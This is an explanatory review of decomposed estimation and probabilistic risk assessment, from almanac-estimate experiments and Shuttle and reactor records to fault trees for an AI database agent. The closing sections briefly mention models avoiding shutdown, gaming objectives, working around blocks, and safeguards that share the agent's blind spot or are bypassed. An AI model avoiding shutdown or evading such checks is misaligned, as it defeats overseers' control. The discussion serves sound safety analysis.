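| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | 831.3, 351.0 | 147.8, 184.7 |

The decomposed estimates were significantly more accurate in 9 of the 13 comparisons and slightly worse in only one. They also contained fewer very large errors. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

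Decomposition helped most with the quantities the students knew least about, as the formula for products would predict. If direct estimates of the number of families are off by a factor of 1.3, two parts with unrelated errors would each have to be within a factor of 1.2 to match their accuracy. When direct estimates are off by a factor of 100, as they were for tobacco in the first group, four parts with unrelated errors could each be off by a factor of ten and still match their accuracy.

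The size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction. When students estimated the tobacco figure directly, the typical error ranged from a factor of 9 in one group to a factor of 103 in another. About 25 students in each group answered directly, and the experimenters changed the wording and instructions as they went. Even with decomposition, typical estimates for the postcard question were still off by a factor of more than 100.

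### Numbers that nobody has a feel for

In 1988 MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar study with 16 problems and also found that decomposition improved accuracy. MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that the benefit came from a particular kind of problem, so they picked out two sets from the data. In six problems, such as the number of cigarettes or the amount of petrol, the answer had more than seven digits and people's direct estimates varied widely. Decomposition cut the typical error on these problems from a factor of 99.3 to 3.0. In five problems with smaller answers and more agreement, such as the number of physicians, decomposition raised the typical error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

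People, including researchers, have little feel for very large numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that the 1975 article gave the postcard total as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. The wrong figure implies more than 10,000 cards for every inhabitant of greater Philadelphia, yet later papers repeated it without question.

Since they had sorted the old problems after seeing the results, MacGregor and Armstrong also ran a new experiment, with 280 people who answered advertisements in the University of Oregon newspaper. Some estimated each quantity directly, others from its parts. The average (geometric mean) error ratios were:

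| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct | Decomposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 3.71 inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
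| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition did better on five of the six large quantities, and the improvement was statistically significant for three of them (area, accidents and wheat). It did worse on three of the four small quantities, but only the result for Argentine immigrants was significant by itself. On the fourth, the coin, it did significantly better. The evidence that decomposition helps with large, unfamiliar quantities is therefore fairly good, and stronger than the evidence that it hurts with ordinary ones.

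The figure of 1.9 for car accidents can't be quite right. Another table in the paper shows that a quarter of the decomposed estimates were below 1.2 million, about twenty times too low, and another quarter were above 63 million. Those two quarters alone would put the average error at 2.7 or more. The decomposed estimates were still probably far better than the direct guesses, three quarters of which were below about 1.5 million.

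The question about immigrants shows how a breakdown can go wrong. Its breakdown began with the population of the United States, so people estimating a four-digit number first had to estimate a nine-digit one, and their median estimate of the population was off by a factor of nearly two. The remaining factors have to multiply to roughly one in 90,000 to get from about 260 million people down to 2,800. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to guess too high for very small numbers, just as they guess too low for very large ones. Three quarters of the decomposed estimates were above about 4,000, and a quarter were above 550,000.

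### Why the experiments disagree

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, also used almanac quantities, but asked for five points on a probability distribution instead of a single number. One group judged each quantity directly, another followed the experimenters' breakdown, and a third made up its own. Neither kind of decomposition significantly improved the accuracy of the middle estimates or the calibration of the distributions.

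Decomposition did change the direction of the errors. When people judged directly, they tended to guess too low, and the true value was often above their 99th percentile. With either kind of decomposition, they tended to guess too high, and the true value was often below their 1st percentile.

The same reversal appears in some of MacGregor and Armstrong's data. The middle half of the direct estimates for men's trousers ran from 1 million to 100 million pairs, all below the correct 124 million. The middle half of the decomposed estimates ran from 117 million to 3.4 billion. If decomposition generally replaces a guess that is too low with one that is too high, its value depends on how low the direct guess would have been. An estimate three times too high is a great improvement on one a hundred times too low, but no improvement on one three times too low. This probably accounts for much of the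 disagreement between the experiments. It also fits MacGregor and Armstrong's report that Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) found decomposition more accurate for three quantities whose true values had at least eight digits, such as a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii.

Two other explanations look weaker. Poor knowledge of basic facts can't easily explain the lack of benefit in Henrion and colleagues' experiment, because they told people the population of the United States, which should have helped decomposition. People also rated the parts as easier to estimate than the whole, so they didn't seem to find the parts harder. Apparently the parts can feel easier to estimate even when the estimates aren't accurate enough to improve the product.

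It is also unclear whether it matters who chooses the parts. Henrion and colleagues found no difference between the experimenters' breakdowns and people's own. In a small trial by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 students who made their own breakdowns did worse than 11 who received one, but the difference was not significant. *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic, 1989) showed that people can learn to build complete and useful breakdowns, but a single wrong fact in one could seriously bias the answer.

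### Deciding in advance

MacGregor and Armstrong used their results to develop a procedure for choosing between direct estimation and decomposition. If people say they know little about a quantity, the analyst asks roughly 20 of them to estimate it directly. If the highest quarter of the answers averages seven digits or more, the analyst also tries a decomposition and compares the spread of answers from the two methods. If the direct estimates vary less, the analyst uses them.

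That last step would have failed badly for car accidents. The direct estimates agreed more closely than the decomposed ones, so the rule would have selected them, although they were off by a factor of 93. They agreed because nearly everyone guessed far too low. For athletic shoes, the decomposed estimates agreed more closely, but at least three quarters of them were more than twice the correct number. Agreement is evidence of how much random error is left, but it is weak evidence about a bias that everyone shares.

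Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. With decomposition, the figures were 33% and 9%. Decomposition therefore made people slightly less overconfident, but no more of their answers were nearly right. Its main benefit was fewer huge errors.

These experiments dealt with large quantities, not tiny probabilities. By analogy, it is reasonable to guess that decomposition is most useful for probabilities like the chance of a core melt, which is too small for anyone to have a feel for, but this stretches the evidence. There is much less evidence for events with ordinary odds. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few researchers had compared decomposed forecasts with direct ones. The successes they found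 mostly involved splitting a time series into parts such as trend and season, which is quite different from multiplying the probabilities of steps. They also cite a warning that decomposition can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when people tire from making so many judgments. The review suggests that four forecasters could run a useful test of multiplied probabilities in less than six hours.

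### Tests on AI forecasters

Language models make such tests cheaper, because they can answer the same question in many ways without getting tired. Researchers usually grade their forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

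Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested decomposition on 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a drug by the end of the year. An AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question given this material. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 without the sub-questions to 0.132 with them. The version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of 10,000 resamples of the questions, so the improvement is probably real.

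The researchers also split the score into calibration error, where lower is better, and refinement, where higher is better, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but refinement also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083. So the sub-questions made the probabilities more realistic without making the model any better at telling which events would happen. Calibration had plenty of room to improve, since the models' average forecasts on the full set of 1,499 questions were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened.

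In this experiment, Gemini read the sub-forecasts and made its own forecast rather than multiplying them, which avoids compounding their errors. The version with sub-questions also drew on more research, most of it gathered two days later. Without a comparison in which the agents spent the same extra effort on the main question, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the decomposition.

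Prompting a model to decompose a forecasting question seems to do little for its accuracy. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions and no web research. Compared with a plain request for a probability, a prompt to break the event down worsened the Brier score by 0.007, a prompt to make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from parts) worsened it by 0.008, and a prompt to break the time period down improved it by 0.008. None of these three differences was statistically significant. A prompt to reason in Bayesian steps worsened the score by 0.030, a statistically significant difference. A prompt to start from how often similar events had happened, which is a black-box estimate, improved it by 0.011, but that difference was not significant.

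A model that breaks down a question by itself also has to choose good sub-questions. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the sub-questions their forecasts would depend on. The researchers then generated many forecasts of the same event and looked for where the forecasts differed. Across 59 basketball games and 15 other events, the sub-questions the models had named matched the actual points of difference less often than a random shuffle would have. For example, when forecasting whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model might name the airline's cash reserves in advance, while its forecasts actually differed over how much a rival's recent bankruptcy mattered.

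This doesn't prove that the sub-questions were bad. Forecasts that all make the same assumption about cash won't disagree about it, even though the airline's survival may depend on it. Reber and colleagues describe a benchmark, CruxBench, that avoids this problem by measuring how far the answer to a model's chosen sub-question moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits of information, against 0.007 for a baseline that picked a moment at random.

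## How have detailed risk assessments compared with one another and with experience?

Nobody can observe the true probability that a given reactor will melt its core, so detailed risk assessments have to be checked indirectly. One way is to have several teams assess the same plant and see whether their results agree.

### Several teams, one plant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, ran a series of such comparisons, called benchmark exercises, in the 1980s. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists four, on system reliability, common-cause failure, human error and accident sequences. In the exercise on common-cause failure, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system, a backup water supply, at the Grohnde reactor in Germany. The organisers wanted to measure the uncertainties and eventually agree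 on a standard procedure, according to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987). *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) describes the exercise on human error, which fifteen teams from eleven countries joined. In one of its two cases, on routine testing and maintenance, the teams had to estimate how likely a test was to cause a failure or leave one undetected.

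The two-pump cooling system shows why common-cause failure deserved a separate exercise. Teams with the same component data could estimate the probability of the top event at anywhere from 0.00011 to about 0.004, depending on how they treated shared causes. To reconcile their estimates, they would have to agree on the fault tree.

*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) reviews exercises in which teams estimated how likely a gas release was to kill members of the public. The teams had the same source data but chose their own methods, and their estimates commonly differed by a factor of more than a thousand and, at the extreme, by a factor of a million.

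Rae and colleagues argue that a method can't be accurate if competent people get very different answers from it. They mention an NRC study of five reactors, in which the estimated risk of an early death near two of the plants was a tenth of the permitted level. That margin is reassuring only if the estimate is right to within a factor of ten. They reject the claim that such assessments in general are accurate enough to compare with a target.

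This is probably too strong for a fault tree of one water system. The risk from a gas release also depends on the wind and on where people are standing, so assessors have much more to disagree about. Still, they found no study that contradicted the benchmark results. They were also sceptical of claims on the other side, and traced one statement that fault trees underestimate risk "often by many orders of magnitude" to a hypothetical remark, not to evidence. They think commissioning several conflicting assessments might be worth the money, since each could reveal something about the plant that the others missed.

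### The arithmetic

Teams with the same tree and data can still get a wrong answer if their software approximates badly. Most programs multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and add the results. This approximation caused negligible error for the valve and pumps, but real models are far larger.

In *Can We Trust PSA?*, Epstein and Rauzy checked the standard method on a large event-tree model from the nuclear industry. ("PSA", or probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA.) They calculated all 181 accident sequences exactly using *binary decision diagrams*. Such a diagram branches on one basic event at a time, so no two paths through it can happen together and their probabilities can be added. In the cooling system example, cooling fails if the valve fails, with probability 0.00001, or if the valve works but both pumps fail, with probability 0.99999 × 0.01 × 0.01.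 The total is exactly 0.000109999.

The standard method gave wrong results for a significant proportion of the sequences. It also misranked components, though less often. Epstein and Rauzy warned against drawing firm conclusions from one model, but they identified three approximations that could cause problems in any large model.

Adding the probabilities of cut sets counts their overlaps more than once. Suppose a system has six parts that each fail independently with probability 0.1, and the system fails if any three parts fail. There are 20 minimal cut sets with probability 0.001 each, so the sum is 0.02, which is 26% higher than the exact answer of 0.01585. Subtracting the overlap between every pair of cut sets gives 0.01009, which is too low.

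Programs also discard the least probable cut sets to save time and memory. Suppose a program keeps a thousand cut sets with probability 10⁻⁹ each and drops a million with probability 10⁻¹¹ each. It reports a total of one in a million, but the discarded sets would add another ten in a million, so the result is too low by a factor of eleven.

The remaining approximation is to ignore the systems that work. A path through an event tree may require one system to work and another to fail, but minimal cut sets contain only failures. If a severe earthquake gives each of two systems an independent 50% chance of failing, the probability that the first works and the second fails is 25%. A program that ignores the first system's success would calculate 50%. Under ordinary conditions, this makes little difference because the chance that the first system works is nearly 1.

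Some of these errors raise the result and others lower it, so they may partly cancel, but an analyst can't assume that they will. EPRI's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), from the US electricity industry's research institute, warns that as a program adds more cut sets, its total eventually exceeds the true value, and nobody can tell when. The excess comes from double counting, which is very small if failure probabilities are below one in 1,000 but can be significant if events with probabilities above one in ten appear in many cut sets.

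Full plant models can be solved exactly. NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* records Epstein telling a 2007 meeting that a colleague, Nusbaumer, had solved a very large model of the Leibstadt nuclear plant without discarding anything. One of Nusbaumer's smaller diagrams had 37,000 nodes and represented a billion cut sets. But an exact solution doesn't correct errors in the fault tree, such as leaving out the cable that feeds both pumps.

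### Two Shuttles in 135 flights

NASA and its contractors estimated the Space Shuttle's risk many times, and those estimates can be compared with its record over 135 missions. Two of those missions ended in the loss of the shuttle, a rate of about one in 68. Challenger broke up during launch in 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia broke up during reentry in 2003.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that estimates inside NASA differed by a factor of a thousand. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

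Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, collect most of the other estimates in this table. The last two columns show what each would imply if it had applied to all 135 flights:

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses | Chance of two or more losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NASA managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in a million |
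| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982, from engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.01–0.14 | Below 1% |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
| Weatherwax, 1983, drawing more on failure data | 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |
| Limited PRA, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 1.0 | 28% |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 | 11% |
| Full PRAs, 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | 1.5–2.2 | 44–65% |

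Two losses are enough to reject the managers' figure and the Wiggins estimate, but too few to choose between the estimates of 1 in 35 and 1 in 131.

The average over all flights also hides large changes in risk. In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), NASA used its final PRA and 30 years of flight experience to work out what the risk had been at earlier dates. Benjamin and colleagues report that the result for the first flight was 1 in 12. The space news site collectSPACE gave slightly worse figures from NASA's safety office, 1 in 9 for the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. By these figures, even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten.

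Weatherwax's estimate came closest of those made before Challenger. A cruder black-box estimate would have done better still. Worldwide, 390 of the 4,378 rocket launches between 1957 and 1999 failed, or about 1 in 11. NASA argued in a 1985 document that such records did not apply because they came from unmanned rockets, whereas the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

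The close match between 1 in 11 and 1 in 12 is partly luck, because it depends on which launches the analyst counts. New launchers lost 21 of 75 flights, or 28%, across their first five launches each. An analyst who used that figure would have expected the Shuttle to lose one or two of its first five flights, but it lost none. Rocket records also don't cover the return to Earth, which is when Columbia broke up.

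Before Challenger, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. By the rule of three, this supports only an upper bound of 1 in 8 on the risk per flight, which is compatible with a true risk of 1 in 10. But people at NASA took the record as evidence of safety. Feynman found that they often accepted a risk because they had flown with it before and nothing had happened.

The retrospective figures may be somewhat high. If they are right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was between 7% and 12%. That is not low enough to refute them, but an analyst who already knows which parts destroyed two Shuttles could easily overestimate the probability that those parts would fail.

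### When the vehicle changes

According to Hamlin, the Shuttle's risk did not fall steadily as flights accumulated. It barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main causes. The redesign after Challenger then cut it by about 40%, Benjamin and colleagues report, and other improvements followed. Later, a government directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank. As a result, more debris struck the Shuttle and the risk rose by about 80%. Changes after Columbia reduced it by about 35%.

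The flight record could not have shown the risk from the new foam, since it came almost entirely from flights with the old foam. A tree with a branch for debris would have let analysts consider the effect of the change. In practice that didn't help, and the 1998 analysis, from about the time of the change, gave the lowest risk of any post-Challenger assessment in the table. By the last flights, the overall record overstated the Shuttle's risk because it still included losses of vehicles that NASA had since modified.

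A black-box estimate can be badly wrong after a good redesign. The American Thor rocket failed on five of its ten launches in its first year. Engineers replaced its unreliable components and developed it into the Delta, which failed on only 14 of 271 launches up to 1999. Applying Thor's first-year failure rate to Delta would have predicted about 135 failures.

Benjamin and colleagues tested whether a thorough PRA could have estimated the Shuttle's risk correctly in 1981. They took the retrospective model and lowered the probabilities of a debris strike and a booster failure to what analysts might have assigned without knowing about the two accidents. The estimated risk for the first flight fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. A full decomposition would therefore have underestimated the risk by a factor of 3.5 and given nearly the same answer as Weatherwax.

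Adding more branches to the tree would not have closed that gap. Engineers already knew that the rubber O-rings in the boosters could fail in the cold and that foam from the tank could damage the Shuttle, but they underestimated both dangers. This was partly because earlier flights had survived them and partly because nobody had tested the model of foam damage over the full range of flight conditions. A tree drawn in 1981 could have included both causes and still given them probabilities that were far too low.

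### A meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years

When the Reactor Safety Study published its estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, no commercial reactor had melted. The NRC asked seven reviewers to assess the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), they wrote that they thought fault and event trees were sound and that the NRC should use them more, but they had much less confidence in the study's figures.

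Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. The study's poor treatment of common-cause failures and doubts about its completeness suggested that the estimate was too low. But the study also used many of the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer, and it did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as they had during the Browns Ferry fire. The reviewers were certain only that the error bands were too narrow, and they could not say by how much.

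The operating record was too short to test the study's estimate. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt, which by the rule of three puts the upper limit on the melt rate at one in 100 reactor-years. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, and only its model supported a rate below that limit. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, added a footnote doubting that the method could give high confidence in a probability well below the limit set by experience.

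The NRC accepted much of the criticism. The anti-nuclear group WISE quotes the NRC as saying that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. The industry was less persuaded. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results were too optimistic by a factor of four at most, and were most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12. It agreed that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13. The article *WASH-1400* (1981), which compared the study with operating experience, repeated the industry view that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly understated".

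By then, there had been an accident at Three Mile Island. In 1979, a valve there stuck open, the reactor slowly lost coolant, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency water. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting one of the study's most useful results, which was that small leaks, human errors and minor disturbances contributed a lot to the risk. The study had identified the right kind of accident, but its calculation left out the control room's inadequate diagnostic equipment, which Benjamin and colleagues say was the main reason the core melted.

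### Counting the meltdowns

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues compare this record with the study's estimate in several ways, and the last row adds another:

| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of the study's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
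| All three accidents | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Three Mile Island and Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Fukushima only, as the one known risk | 1 | 15,080 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |
| Every reactor that melted | 5 | 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |

They count Fukushima as one accident because it had one initiating event. They describe its three melts as two reactors and a fuel pool, but the cores of three reactors melted. Counting accidents makes sense for testing how often accidents start, but an estimate per reactor should arguably count each reactor that melted down.

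The figure of 1 in 2,000 is the least fair to the study, because the period it covers ends soon after a second accident. The figure of 1 in 15,000 is too favourable. It leaves out Three Mile Island because the study had not modelled the control-room equipment, and Chernobyl because its operators made mistakes of a kind that risk analyses did not cover. This figure shows that the study's estimates were good for the risks it included, but a test of its total must also count the accidents it missed.

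A better reason for excluding Chernobyl is that it was a Soviet reactor of a different type from the two American designs the study covered. But the calculation must then also exclude the reactor-years of all such plants. The plants the study covered have also changed. Engineers redesigned control rooms after Three Mile Island, and even before that they had fixed the valve problem that the study identified as the largest contributor to core melts in one of its two designs. If a risk assessment leads people to fix the problems it finds, the later accident record will look better than the assessment's estimate.

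Three accidents are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. At the usual 95% level, they are compatible with any rate between about 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 24,000 reactor-years. The study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 is just inside that range. If it had been right for the whole world, the chance of three or more accidents by 2012 would have been about 4%. The industry suggested that the study was too pessimistic by a factor of 12. If that applied to core melts everywhere, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 1 in 25,000.

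Analysts can learn more from the record by including near misses, or *precursors*. A plant's risk model can also show how serious a real event was, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains using a broken emergency pump. Suppose inspectors find that pump A in the cooling system has been broken for six months. During that time, cooling after a pipe break depended on only the valve and pump B, so the chance of losing cooling when it was needed was about 0.01 instead of 0.00011. With one pipe break per 1,000 years, the chance of an accident in those six months was 0.0005 × 0.01, or one in 200,000, about 90 times the normal level.

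An analyst can do the same for every such event at every plant, add up the probabilities and divide by the reactor-years of operation to estimate the accident rate without waiting for accidents. The estimate reflects failures that really happened, including ones nobody had put in a tree, but the analyst still needs a tree to work out how close each event came to an accident. If pump B shares a hidden weakness with pump A, the method will underestimate the danger just as the original assessment did.

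### Multiplying for what the model leaves out

NASA routinely adds reserves to its estimates of cost, mass and schedule because projects tend to exceed them, but it had no such rule for calculated accident probabilities. Its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel objected in its 2014 report that the real risk of the new Orion spacecraft and its rocket could be significantly higher than the advertised risk, especially on early flights. One reason, according to *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018), is that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) typically describes a mature vehicle, after testing and flights have removed many of the early causes of failure.

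Benjamin and colleagues propose a margin for risks that are unknown or underappreciated. It depends less on the machine than on how people build and run it. Written as a multiplier for the calculated risk before a system first operates, their guidelines are roughly these:

| Multiply by | Conditions | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | Several launchers after 125 flights |
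| 2 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, familiar technology | Delta |
| 3 | Moderate time pressure with cost at least equal to safety, or heavy pressure and new technology with safety first | Atlas |
| 5 | Heavy time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, new technology | Shuttle |
| Up to 10 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, very new technology | Soyuz and Molniya |

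For example, if NASA will tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew and the multiplier is 5, the PRA's estimate must be no higher than 1 in 500.

The multipliers are less precise than they look in the table. Most of the early rockets had no PRA, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the "known" part of the risk from later flights. They calculated the initial failure rate from the first ten failures, which for Atlas came in 19 flights, and they acknowledge that other methods give very different rates. Their analysis of Delta found almost no unknown risk, which would support a multiplier of 1 rather than 2. They also fit smooth curves in which the total risk halves about every 40 flights, whereas Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps.

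The reactor record cannot confirm the multipliers either, because it is part of the evidence for the multiplier of 5. Multiplying the Reactor Safety Study's estimate by 5 gives one core melt in 4,000 reactor-years, close to the observed one in 5,000. A real test would need systems that were not used to set the multipliers.

It is also debatable whether the allowance should be a multiple of the calculated risk at all. Benjamin and colleagues argue that measures against a known danger often protect against others. After the Columbia accident, astronauts photographed the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. They accept that the argument fails when a fix is narrow. For instance, duplicating every modelled part could cut the calculated risk from one in 1,000 to one in a million while the risk from omitted external events stayed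 at one in 10,000. A multiplier of 5 would have been more than enough before the change, but afterwards it gives one in 200,000, too low by a factor of 20.

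## Can a deployed AI system be broken into components?

A parts list is useful for a reactor or a Shuttle because different people designed, built and tested the parts separately. This is only partly true of an AI product. Its central part is a *model*, a neural network with billions of numerical weights that a computer adjusted during training. The rest is ordinary software and people. In an *AI agent*, the software lets the model act as well as answer, by running commands or filling in web forms.

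### The model and its surroundings

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its databases. The agent's permissions determine which databases it can reach. An automated check inspects each command before it runs, an employee approves or rejects it, and backups let the company restore lost data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats whole systems of this kind, including their tools and interfaces, as the object of assessment, rather than the model alone.

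Most of the components around the model can be analysed like any other machinery. The company can check whether the agent's permissions cover the live database, run restoration drills to measure how often the backups fail, and add dummy commands to the queue to measure how many the approver lets through. This level of the breakdown often matters most, and it requires no understanding of the model. For example, an agent with read-only access can't delete anything, however badly it behaves.

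### Why the network stays in one piece

The model itself is harder to divide. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare it with a power grid. An analyst can diagram how the grid's generators, transformers and breakers connect, then combine their failure rates. Conventional software with well-defined modules allows a similar analysis, but modern neural networks mostly don't.

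A network has parts, and anyone with a copy can list its layers and weights. Engineers can count how often a pump fails because it was designed for a specific function. Nobody assigned functions to the layers, and the same weights may help to write a poem and a database command. When the model deletes the wrong table, no part has broken, because every weight still has the value that training gave it. Nothing had broken either when the controller stopped the cooling pumps at low water.

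Wisakanto and colleagues also argue that a model's failure rate will change over time. Developers retrain and replace models, so last month's figure may describe a different model. Unlike a valve, a model can also develop ways to fail that nobody designed, for example by meeting the letter of its objective in a way its developers didn't expect. They conclude that the usual calculations from component failure rates are insufficient. That seems right for the model, but the permissions and backups are still as easy to analyse as before.

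Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what the insides of a network do. Wisakanto and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these efforts had not made a component analysis practical. By late 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was using the methods to investigate security incidents from that summer, including whether the models had realised that they were on the real internet (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Such work can help explain a particular incident, but a fault tree requires the rate at which each internal mechanism fails across all the agent's tasks. Interpretability research had not produced these rates for any leading model.

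Analysts therefore usually represent the model in a fault tree as one basic event, such as "the agent issues a harmful command", with a probability estimated from tests. Without examining the network's internals, they can still divide that event by type of mistake, such as misreading the request, mistaking the live database for a test copy, or working around a block. This is useful if the safeguards catch some types more often than others, which is also why it was useful to separate an amplifier's short circuits from its open circuits.

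### Estimating what the tests never showed

By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a harmful output support only an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the rate of harmful outputs, while a popular model may handle billions of queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from each test by estimating the probability that a given query produces a bad answer, which they call its *elicitation probability*. Testers normally ask a question once and record only whether the answer was bad. The elicitation probability could be estimated by sampling many answers to the same query or, with less computation, by calculating the probability the model gives to one particular bad answer.

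Much of the risk comes from the few worst queries, so what matters is how bad the worst one gets as the number of queries grows. Let *p*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, Jones and colleagues found that

−ln(−ln *p*(*n*))

rises roughly in a straight line with ln *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose *p*(100) is one in 9 million and *p*(1,000) is one in 3,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −16 and −8, so multiplying the number of queries by ten halves the logarithm. If the pattern continues, the logarithm will be about −4 at 10,000 queries and −2 at 100,000, corresponding to probabilities of about one in 55 and one in 7. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

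Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more, although the probabilities were mostly tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

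They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as avoiding shutdown when its operators gave it different standing instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it isn't limited to a list of options.

In all these experiments, the test queries came from the same source as the later ones. The method extrapolates from a small number of queries to a larger number within the same kind of use. Like the cooling tests with a full tank, it can't show what happens under conditions the testers left out.

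### An agent that deletes live data

In a tree for the database agent, the top event is "the agent deletes live data that the company needed". Suppose that the agent issues a harmful command in 0.001 of its tasks, that the automated check misses 5% of harmful commands, and that the human approver misses 20%. The deletion needs all three, so they go under an AND gate:

0.001 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.00001

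That is one task in 100,000, so a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day should expect a deletion every ten days.

This calculation assumes independence. The table shows how the answer changes under four other assumptions, each on its own:

| Assumption | Chance per task | Time between deletions at 10,000 tasks a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The safeguards fail independently | 1 in 100,000 | 10 days |
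| The check shares the agent's blind spot and misses 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 day |
| 4% of harmful commands look harmless to both the check and the approver | 1 in 24,000 | 2.4 days |
| The approver can overrule the check, and dismisses 10% of its correct alarms | 1 in 9,500 | 1 day |
| 1% of harmful commands bypass both safeguards | 1 in 50,000 | 5 days |

If the check is also a language model with similar training, it may often miss the same harmful commands that the agent mistook for sensible ones. The testers could have correctly measured the 5% miss rate using harmful commands written by people, but the tree needs the miss rate for the harmful commands this agent issues.

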